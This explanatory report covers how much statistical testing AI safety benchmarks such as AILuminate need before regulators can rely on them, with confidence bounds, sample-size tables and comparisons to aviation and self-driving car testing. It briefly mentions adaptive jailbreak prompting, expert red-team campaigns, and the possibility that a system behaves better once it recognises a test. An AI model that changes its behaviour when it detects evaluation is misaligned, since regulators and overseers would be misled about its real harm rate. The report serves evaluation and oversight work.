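# How much testing an AI safety benchmark needs before regulators can rely on it

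## What a safety benchmark is asked to prove

A safety benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI system behaves harmfully. Testers give the system a fixed set of situations, usually written requests to a chatbot, and report the percentage of responses that break a stated rule. AI developers publish these percentages when they release a new model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) observes that regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight.

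The European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and China's measures on generative AI all create a demand for measurable safety evidence, but none of them prescribes a particular benchmark, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out. This leaves open how many situations a regulator should want tested, how many times each should be repeated, and how many people should check the answers. These numbers depend on what the benchmark score has to prove.

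### From a scenario to a harm rate

AILuminate is a good example to follow from start to finish. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, built the benchmark with the AI Verify Foundation, and the paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the steps.

AILuminate's designers first chose 12 categories of harm, among them violent crime, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and specialised advice on health, money, law or elections. Three suppliers then wrote prompts in the voice of either a naive user, who asks directly for something dangerous, or a knowledgeable one, who tries a simple trick such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The official set holds 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, and MLCommons keeps it secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to it. Each prompt is a *scenario*, or test situation. In AILuminate a scenario is a single message,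 but in other benchmarks it may be a scripted conversation.

The system then responds. Each execution of a scenario is a *run*. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same scenario can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

A person, called a *rater*, or an AI model, called a *judge*, then scores the response. AILuminate uses a group of judges, and a program combines their verdicts. To train some of these judges, MLCommons had three raters label each response in a sample and took the majority vote. Raters still check a small share of the results. People could score every response, but this would be slow and their verdicts would be hard to repeat.

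The last step is to divide the number of harmful responses by the total number of responses, which gives the *harm rate*. For example, 12 harmful responses to the 12,000 prompts would be a harm rate of 0.1%.

Kaur argues that this figure depends not only on the system but also on how testers provoke it, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker they have in mind and how they chose the scenarios. Changing any of these can change the figure considerably, even when the system stays the same. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the system it was attacking, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability". They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that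 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass/fail proportion, typically without stating its uncertainty.

### What three failures in 300 can establish

Suppose a tester runs a chatbot once on each of 300 independent scenarios and finds three harmful responses, an observed rate of 1%. Another 300 scenarios of the same kind might have produced one harmful response, or six, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 1%.

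The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harmful responses here runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the true rate were 2.9%, a test of this size would produce three or fewer harmful responses only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.2%, the test would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time. Rates outside the interval fit the result badly, but any rate inside it remains plausible. The "95%" refers to the method, which over many such tests would produce intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

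A regulator will mostly care about the top end of the confidence interval. Three failures in 300 are compatible with a system that does harm nearly three times as often as the test found. If only the top end matters, the tester can assign the whole 5% chance of error to it, which gives an *upper confidence bound* of about 2.6%.

All this assumes that the scenarios are independent. Suppose the 300 responses came from 30 scenarios run ten times each, and all three harmful ones came from the same scenario. The observed rate is still 1%, but the tester has looked at 30 situations and found one that produced harmful responses about a third of the time. Further runs would give a more precise failure rate for that scenario but reveal almost nothing about situations that nobody tried.

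NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a statistical publication of February 2026, makes the corresponding distinction between performance on the exact questions in a benchmark and performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider intervals because they include the chance involved in choosing the questions. NIST's statisticians also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. In their data, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The averages don't show that the models were steadier from run to run on the table task but varied more from question to question. A tester would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from repeat runs on the fallacy task.

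Evaluations of chatbots in health care tend to generate only one output for each pairing of scenario and question, according to *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities*. This matters less for an average over many scenarios, because NIST's analysis allows a valid interval from one run of each. But single runs hide scenarios that fail only occasionally.

### Accepting, comparing, watching

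A regulator might use a harm rate to accept or reject a system based on a set limit, to compare two systems or versions, or to monitor a system after release. The same 300 responses are more useful for some of these purposes than for others.

To accept a system, a regulator must set a limit on its harm rate before the test, and the upper confidence bound on the measured rate must fall below that limit. With three failures in 300, the chatbot clears a limit of 3% but misses a limit of 2%, even though its observed rate is 1%. The main error to guard against is *false certification*, which means passing a system whose true harm rate is above the limit. The measured rate must also be accurate in absolute terms, because a judge that overlooks a third of the harmful responses makes the system look safer than it is.

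AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", has the form of an acceptance decision, in which no more than 0.1% of responses may break the rules. The designers set this limit beyond the reach of the systems of the time, to encourage progress, and they apply it to the observed rate. For a single hazard category, the grade therefore allows one violation in 1,000 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.6%, more than five times the limit. The grade is fine as a target, but a regulator could not treat it as proof that the true rate is within the limit.

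The other four AILuminate grades depend on the ratio of a system's harm rate to that of a reference drawn from the best-scoring small, openly available models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Poor" means three times or more. AILuminate's judges tend to call harmless responses harmful, but Ghosh and colleagues argue that much of this bias cancels in the ratio because the reference rate carries it too. This is reasonable as long as the judges misread the system and the reference equally often. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues report error bands that can span more than one grade.

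A difference between two versions' scores can still be due to chance. Suppose a chatbot gives three harmful responses on 300 scenarios, and an updated version gives six on the same scenarios. The harm rate has doubled, but even in the clearest case, where the update repeats the old version's three failures and adds three more, the versions differ on only three scenarios. If they were equally safe, three differences would all go in the same direction one time in four. A comparison therefore has to test both versions on the same scenarios, and on enough of them to tell the versions apart. It still doesn't show whether either version is safe enough to sell.

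After an AI system is released, its users determine the situations it faces, and the developer may change the system. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance, treats evaluation before sale and monitoring after sale as separate topics. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This approach makes sense only if monitoring would detect harm early enough to limit it.

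Monitoring a deployed system requires a count of harms, a count of uses to divide them by, a baseline, and a rule for raising the alarm. The rule has to account for repeated checks, because a weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, even if nothing has changed. Rerunning the original benchmark each week would help detect an update that made the system worse, but not a change in what people ask it to do.

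### "Regulatory-grade"

The phrase "regulatory-grade" comes from health data. Hospitals, insurers and disease registries collect records during routine care, and drug companies want regulators to accept conclusions from these "real-world data" alongside clinical trials. *Harnessing the power of real-world evidence (RWE)* (Miksad and Abernethy, 2017) offered a checklist for regulatory-grade data quality. In 2018, the drug company Roche bought Flatiron Health, which assembles cancer records for research, for $1.9 billion. Commentators took the deal as a call for a common regulatory-grade standard, as in Reuters Events' *Seeking the Holy Grail of RWE*.

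Drug regulators have settled on a shared principle, fitness for purpose, but not on a single threshold. Sakamoto, Bando and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for generating real-world evidence with regulatory-grade relevance and reliability*, compared the American, European and Japanese regulators and found that all of them judge data by its relevance and reliability for the intended use, but that their operational thresholds differ. Borfitz (2020), in *Making the (Regulatory) Grade With Real-World Data*, reported similar advice from a policy researcher at Duke University, who said that acceptable thresholds depend on the research question and on the clinical and regulatory context. Estep (2026), Flatiron's chief product officer, now rejects the idea of a permanent "regulatory-grade" label, writing in *From data to decisions* that a dataset that meets the standard for one question may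 not meet it for another.

Consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* to settle the purpose of a test first, because every later choice follows from it. But the group's guidance does not cover how to interpret results or how to test how likely a system is to behave in a given way, which is what a harm rate is meant to measure. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) notes that regulators also have little guidance on how much testing they can justify demanding.

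The health-data experience suggests a working definition of regulatory-grade evidence as evidence good enough for a named decision at a stated risk of error. Anyone who calls a benchmark regulatory-grade must therefore say for which decision and at what risk of error. For example, they could claim that a result is good enough to accept a particular chatbot against a 3% limit, with at most a 5% risk of false certification, and others could check the claim.

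### Observations, scoring and validity

Such a claim has to meet three separate requirements. There must be enough observations, the scoring must be consistent, and the test must have *validity*: it must measure what its users say it measures, and its results must hold outside the test. (Kaur's own list of three splits validity in two, asking whether the test inputs resemble real use and whether good behaviour extends beyond the particular prompts, and takes the scoring rule as fixed.)

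Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. A tester asks it thousands of medical questions and counts a response as harmful if it gives advice without a warning to consult a professional. The rule is easy to apply, so scoring is consistent, and the large number of questions makes the confidence interval narrow. But a chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose will pass if it adds the warning. AILuminate uses nearly the same rule. Under its instructions, raters look for a disclaimer and disregard whether the advice appears true. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark ignores inaccurate medical advice, among other hazards, and write that its taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

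So the tester changes the rule and asks doctors the right question, which is whether each response could injure a patient. But one doctor flags three responses in 300 and another flags 12, so the harm rate is 1% or 4% depending on who scores. Testing thousands more scenarios would make each doctor's figure more precise but wouldn't settle their disagreement. Suppose the doctors then discuss each conversation until they agree, but have time for only 20 and find no harm in any of them. The upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 14%, so the test can't show that the rate is below a limit of 3%.

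Validity is the easiest of these to overlook, because a large test looks thorough. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks that the EU's AI Act identifies as systemic. None of the questions tested the capabilities central to a loss of human control over AI, and a single dataset supplied 96.4% of the questions on bias.

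## How many scenarios a claim requires: the statistical theory

Even if a benchmark scores every scenario correctly and its scenarios are a random sample of the situations the system will meet, the number of scenarios limits what the result can prove. Basic probability theory is enough to calculate that limit.

### When nothing goes wrong

The simplest result to analyse is a clean one, in which the system gives no harmful responses. A system with a true harm rate of p has probability 1 − p of responding safely to one scenario, and probability (1 − p)ⁿ of responding safely to all of n independent scenarios. If its harm rate is 1%, it has a 37% chance of a clean result on 100 scenarios and just under a 5% chance on 299.

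A regulator with a limit of 1% can therefore keep the risk of false certification below 5% by demanding a clean result on 299 scenarios. A system exactly at the limit would slip through less than one time in 20, and a worse system would do so even less often. For any other limit p, the condition is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

This gives 2,995 scenarios for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for a limit of 0.01%, so a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many scenarios.

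When p is small, n is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. A clean result on n scenarios therefore gives an upper confidence bound of about 3/n. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal *JAMA*. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 harmful requests, so a clean result on it supports a bound of only about 0.6%, even if the system is safer than that.

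A zero-failure test needs the fewest scenarios to show that a system's failure rate is below a limit, but it often rejects good systems. If the limit is 1%, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 scenarios without a failure. The regulator can allow some failures if it runs more scenarios. Each of the four tests below has less than a 5% chance of certifying a system whose true failure rate is 1% or higher.

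| Failures allowed | Scenarios needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

Even with three failures allowed, the system with half the permitted failure rate is more likely to fail the test than pass it. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the regulator would need about 1,900 scenarios and would have to allow up to 12 failures. The smallest test that protects the public may therefore be far too small to be fair to the developer, who must either build a system with a failure rate well below the limit or pay for a larger test.

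The regulator also has to choose a row of the table before the test starts. Suppose a tester plans for 299 scenarios, finds a failure, extends the test to 473, finds another and extends it again to 628. Each of these is a valid test by itself, but a system with a harm rate of 1% now has three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 9%.

### What a clean result should do to a regulator's opinion

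The chance that a certified system is unsafe depends on what the regulator had reason to believe before the test, and it can be much higher than the test's 5% risk of false certification. Suppose that 90% of submitted systems are unsafe, with a harm rate of 1%, and the rest have a rate of 0.1%. The 299-scenario test passes about 5% of the unsafe systems and 74% of the others, so 38% of the systems it passes are unsafe. If only half of the submitted systems were unsafe, the figure would be 6%.

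Kaur deals with this by asking how far a clean result should shift the odds that a system is unsafe. She compares two hypotheses: the system has an unacceptable harm rate u, or it has an acceptable rate s. A clean result on n scenarios has probability (1 − u)ⁿ under one hypothesis and (1 − s)ⁿ under the other. Dividing the two gives the *likelihood ratio*:

Λ = [(1 − u) / (1 − s)]ⁿ.

By Bayes' theorem, the regulator multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. In most of Kaur's examples, s is half of u, because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction in harm.

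Suppose a system is tested on 520 scenarios and never fails. If u is 1% and s is 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and a regulator who thought the system equally likely to be unacceptable or acceptable should now put the chance that it is unacceptable at about 7%. If u is 0.1% and s is 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%, because the system would probably pass all 520 scenarios under either hypothesis.

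Turning the formula round gives the number of scenarios for which a clean result reaches a chosen ratio τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − u) / (1 − s)], or roughly −ln τ / (u − s).

Recomputing Kaur's figures, with s at half of u each time, gives the same results as hers:

| Effect of a clean result on the odds that the system is unacceptable | u = 1% | u = 0.1% | u = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
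| Cuts them tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur's two theorems follow from putting a ceiling on n. If nobody can afford more than N independent scenarios, there is a lowest harm rate for which a clean result can reach the ratio τ. With r standing for s/u, it is approximately

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

An affordable benchmark can be large enough only for harm rates above this one, however varied its prompts. If a benchmark is limited to 100,000 scenarios, a clean result can halve the odds only for harm rates above about one in 72,000, and can cut them a hundredfold only for rates above about one in 11,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

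### How costly is a mistake?

The value of τ depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the system has the lower expected cost once the odds that it is unacceptable fall to 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, the clean result has to supply the rest:

τ = 1 / (L × O).

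In Kaur's example, a regulator judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. Then τ is 0.01, and the regulator needs a clean result on 915 scenarios if the unacceptable rate is 1%, or 92,097 if it is 0.01%. A clean result lowers those odds to 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

These numbers depend on the starting odds. A regulator who initially gave the system a 10% chance of being unacceptable would need 478 scenarios instead of 915, and one who put the chance at 90% would need 1,351. The requirement varies less than one might expect because it depends on the logarithm of the odds. The choice of s matters about as much. If "acceptable" meant a harm rate of zero instead of 0.5%, the requirement would fall from 915 to 459.

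The formula gives the number of scenarios needed for a clean result to be convincing, but not the chance of getting one. An acceptable system with a failure rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of a clean result on 915 scenarios. Each failure doubles the odds against the system, and it takes about 138 further clean scenarios to undo that. On average, such a system would need roughly 3,000 scenarios to bring the odds down to 1 to 100, so a test planned for 915 would usually be too short.

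A single failure doesn't always count against a system, though. A system with a failure rate of 1% would fail about five times in 520 scenarios, so one failure is evidence that the true rate is lower. Kaur calculates that, when s is half of u, a single failure in 520 scenarios counts against the system only if u is below about 0.27%. She also remarks that a clean result can outweigh an observed failure. This is true when u is 1%, but in that case both results are evidence of safety.

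Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, and its conclusions depend on several assumptions. The scenarios must be independent and resemble real use, and the system must not behave better because it has recognised a test. The harm rate must refer to one fixed scoring rule, since a stricter rule could raise the rate back into the range that a benchmark can test. The analysis also allows the system only two possible harm rates, whereas a real regulator would have to assign probabilities to many, including rates just above the limit that are very hard to tell from rates just below it.

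### Comparing two systems takes more

Developers often want to show that an update has made a system safer. Suppose an update has cut the true harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. How many scenarios would it take to detect the reduction?

The usual standard is 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, with a 5% chance of announcing one if it doesn't. Each of these percentages corresponds to a number of standard errors on the normal curve, 0.842 and 1.645 respectively. If a and b are the two harm rates, each version needs about

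n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

scenarios. For 1% and 0.5% this is 3,679, as Kaur also finds, or 4,670 if the test has to be able to detect a change in either direction. In a typical test of this size, the old version would fail about 37 times and the new one about 18. With 520 scenarios per version, the power is only 23%.

The comparison requires more than 12 times the 299 scenarios of the zero-failure test. It has to estimate two rates and detect a small difference between them, whereas the zero-failure test only has to rule out one rate. A benchmark can therefore be too small to show that an update helped but large enough to put a useful limit on the harm rate.

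Developers can save much of this effort by testing both versions on the same scenarios. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that if the same scenarios are hard for both versions, the difference between their scores varies less than it would on separate sets of scenarios. In Miller's illustration, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

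When harms are rare, testing both versions on the same scenarios can reduce the number needed even more. Suppose the update fixes half of the old version's failures and introduces no new ones. The two versions then differ on only 0.5% of scenarios, and the update does better on all of them. Five such differences are enough to show that the update is safer, because all five would favour it by chance only 3% of the time. About 1,350 shared scenarios give an 80% chance of seeing at least five. If the update also causes new failures, the number needed rises back towards 3,700.

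Miller's sample-size formula also covers repeated runs. If a tester runs each scenario K times with each version, the number of scenarios needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²/K + σ′²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard errors for the two error rates, ω² is the variation between scenarios in the difference between the versions, and σ² and σ′² are the variation between runs of each version. More runs shrink only the σ terms. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 percentage points to less than 8, but even an infinite number of runs would leave it at about 6.6.

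Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on another example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of three percentage points. The example assumes no variation between runs and plausible values for the other parameters. Regulators shouldn't use this number for safety tests. Three points is a modest difference between two models that answer most questions correctly, but a harm rate of 1% cannot fall by three points, and a rise of three points would quadruple it.

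### Error bars that vanish

Most of these calculations assume that the observed rate roughly follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. Miller recommends the standard interval based on this approximation, x ± 1.96 × √[x(1 − x)/n], where x is the observed rate. The interval works well when a benchmark has thousands of questions and the model gets a fair share of them wrong, but badly when failures are few.

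With no failures, x is 0, so the square root is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. A clean result on 20 scenarios would then imply certainty that the system is perfectly safe. For the chatbot with three failures in 300, the formula gives an interval from −0.1% to 2.1%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. The more serious error is that the one-sided upper confidence bound is 1.9% instead of 2.6%, so the chatbot would pass the 2% limit when it should fail.

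Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated benchmarks to test the normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew true scores evenly from 0 to 100%, generated thousands of small benchmarks and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. The normal "95%" intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

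Averaging over all possible scores understates the problem for safety tests, where the true rate is close to zero. At a true harm rate of 1%, 37% of tests with 100 scenarios have no failures, which gives an interval of zero width. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements: the Wilson interval, a better approximation that standard software provides, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. They consider the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval too cautious because it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level. That objection is fair when comparing models, but the extra caution is useful in an acceptance decision. With no failures in 268 scenarios, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound falls below 1%, yet a system that fails 1% of the time has a 6.8% chance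 of passing all 268. A regulator who has promised to keep the chance of false certification below 5% should therefore use the exact bound.

### Families of similar prompts

Few benchmarks consist of independent scenarios. Designers often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, topic or supposed speaker of each. A system that fails one variant will probably fail others, so ten variants of one template provide less information than ten unrelated scenarios.

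Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of scenarios in each family and ρ, the intra-class correlation, measures how alike the results within a family are. If ρ is 0, the variants behave like unrelated scenarios, and if it is 1, each family succeeds or fails as a block. Dividing the number of scenarios by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

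Even a weak correlation within families greatly reduces the effective sample size when the families are large. Suppose a benchmark has 300 scenarios and ρ is 0.1. If the scenarios form 30 families of ten, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 158. If they form 12 families of 25, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 88.

Repeated runs can be treated the same way, since ten runs of one scenario are a family of ten identical prompts. If every scenario had the same 1% chance of failure, ρ would be 0 and a second run would be as useful as a new scenario. ρ would be 1 if 1% of scenarios always failed and the rest never did, and a second run would then add no information.

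The effective sample size is a good guide to the width of an interval around an average, but Kaur warns that it is only a rough guide to the chance of a clean result. For that, she recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which gives each family its own failure rate. For the 30 families of ten with a ρ of 0.1, putting the effective sample size of 158 into the zero-failure formula gives an estimate that a system with a 1% harm rate would pass 20% of the time. The beta-binomial figure is 12%. Both are higher than the regulator expected, which was a risk below 5% with 300 scenarios. By the beta-binomial calculation, getting the risk below 5% would take 43 families, or 430 scenarios.

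Measured values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its school maths templates into many variants. For a small maths model, ρ was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

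SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, was much less affected. Its ρ was about 0.037, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Miller found large effects in reading tests, where several questions share a passage. In one test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, so they gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent questions.

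All these benchmarks measure ability, and ρ could be quite different for harmful behaviour. If it were as high as for the maths templates, a system with a harm rate of 1% would have a 57% chance of a clean result on the 30 families of ten.

A tester can't easily learn ρ from a benchmark that has few families. Qiu tried the standard remedy of resampling whole families from the test results to estimate the uncertainty. With tasks from two software projects, the resulting "95%" intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with tasks from one project they never did. Intervals widened using ρ from earlier results contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on both benchmarks. This gives regulators a reason to ask developers to publish results by family, so that the next tester knows how many families to use. It's also a reason to pay for new templates before new variants.

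### Very rare failures

Some harms would be unacceptable even at a rate of one in a million. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system is below this rate takes about three million independent scenarios in which the harm never occurs. Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago.

The most critical flight software was meant to have roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this. They started from the same formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs the software receives. At the target failure rate, one copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would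 still take an average of 114 years.

They also considered whether engineers could find and fix faults one by one and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate dropped from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. Each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before, so it takes longer to find and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

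Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can show it hasn't. This matters for chatbots because developers routinely retrain them after testers find a weakness. After retraining, a test without failures is evidence about the new version only if it uses new scenarios.

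According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer knows nothing about a program in advance and sees it run for some time without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. Something very similar holds for scenarios. If all harm rates were equally likely beforehand, 3,000 clean scenarios would give a 50% chance that the next 3,000 uses are also clean, but only a 0.3% chance that the next million are. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

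Self-driving cars are the best-known modern case. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would almost certainly fail the test, because it would be expected to cause three deaths over that distance. Measuring such a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

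*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had reached 271 million miles by September 2026. The distance was therefore achievable, but Waymo covered it in service, with the public already exposed to whatever risk there was. Measuring more common events takes much less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. At these rates, the cars had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be chance.

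Testers of chatbots have an advantage over testers of aircraft and cars because they can run thousands of conversations at once, without waiting for them to happen. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that if a system receives one input a month in use, and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the aircraft standard would take only 16 days. Machine time is therefore less likely to limit chatbot testing than the supply of independent scenarios and reliable verdicts on the responses.

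### Starting from prior evidence

One way around the limit is to use evidence from outside the test. Engineers may know that a system closely resembles an older one with a good record, or that its developer's methods have worked before. In a Bayesian analysis, this knowledge changes the starting odds and can greatly reduce the number of scenarios needed. Kaur's regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. If it is already 99% sure that the system is acceptable, it needs 201 clean scenarios instead of 92,097 for an unacceptable rate of 0.01%, and two for a rate of 1%.

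The conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior belief, so the question is how to justify that belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n earlier projects. An observer who starts from ignorance should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To be 99% sure that it will succeed, the observer would need to have seen 98 successes in a row and to have independent proof that each of those systems was safe enough.

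The earlier systems must also be similar to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity for software. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. The same objection has some force for AI models, because their training methods and abilities change from one generation to the next. A regulator can reasonably let prior evidence halve the number of scenarios required, but should be suspicious when it is used to replace testing altogether.

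### Choosing a more discriminating test

Kaur's own reply is to look for tests that separate safe from unsafe systems more sharply. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe system but in only 10% against a safe one. One failed campaign would cut the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold, and three would cut them by a factor of more than 700. A fixed set of prompts that elicits harm 0.1% of the time from an unsafe system and 0.05% of the time from a safe one would need about 4,400 clean responses to cut the odds ninefold.

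The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on the gap between the attackers' success rates against unsafe and safe systems, so a high success rate alone does not guarantee a good test. If attackers succeed 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 85% against safe ones, five failed campaigns can be weaker evidence of safety than a single failure by a team with a much wider gap.

Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and real ones would be hard to get. To measure the success rate against unsafe systems, a developer needs a model known to be unsafe in the relevant way, and must assume that the model under test would be equally easy to catch. The rate against safe systems is even harder to establish. Testers also have to count campaigns rather than prompts, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out only one trial.

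The approach also supports a different claim. A series of failed campaigns is evidence that a skilled attacker can't readily extract something dangerous, which may be what a regulator wants to know about weapons or cyberattacks, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary users will receive harmful answers.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A third approach extracts more information from each scenario. A system that refuses a dangerous request once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying each time it is asked. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. Testers can measure it by running the request many times or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer.

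Their method looks at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. If the riskiest request in 100 has a certain probability, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a somewhat higher one, the trend may show what to expect in 100,000. In practice, they take the ten riskiest requests from a test and transform their probabilities so that, according to extreme value theory, the points should lie close to a straight line. They then extend the line. (Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.)

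Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with full responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of its runs.

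*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends the idea with a more efficient way to estimate each request's risk, then forecasts the chance that at least one of n future requests will exceed a danger threshold. If a fraction q of all requests exceed it, this chance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the zero-failure formula applied to dangerous requests instead of harmful responses.

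These forecasts cover a range that counting can't reach, but they don't yet prove that a system is within a limit. Jones and colleagues tested them over at most three orders of magnitude and left error bars to later work. In the main experiment the forecast was too low 34% of the time, so a regulator who relied on it couldn't claim a 5% risk of false certification. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers who adapt to the system would break this assumption, and they are the most likely to find its rarest failures.

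## Experiments that repeat or alter the same test

The value of repeating a test depends on how much a system's behaviour varies when the test stays the same. Several teams have measured this variation by rerunning the same scenarios. Others have altered the wording, the answer format or the surrounding software to see how much the score changes.

### The same request, twenty times

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four small open models made by Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. An AI judge labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

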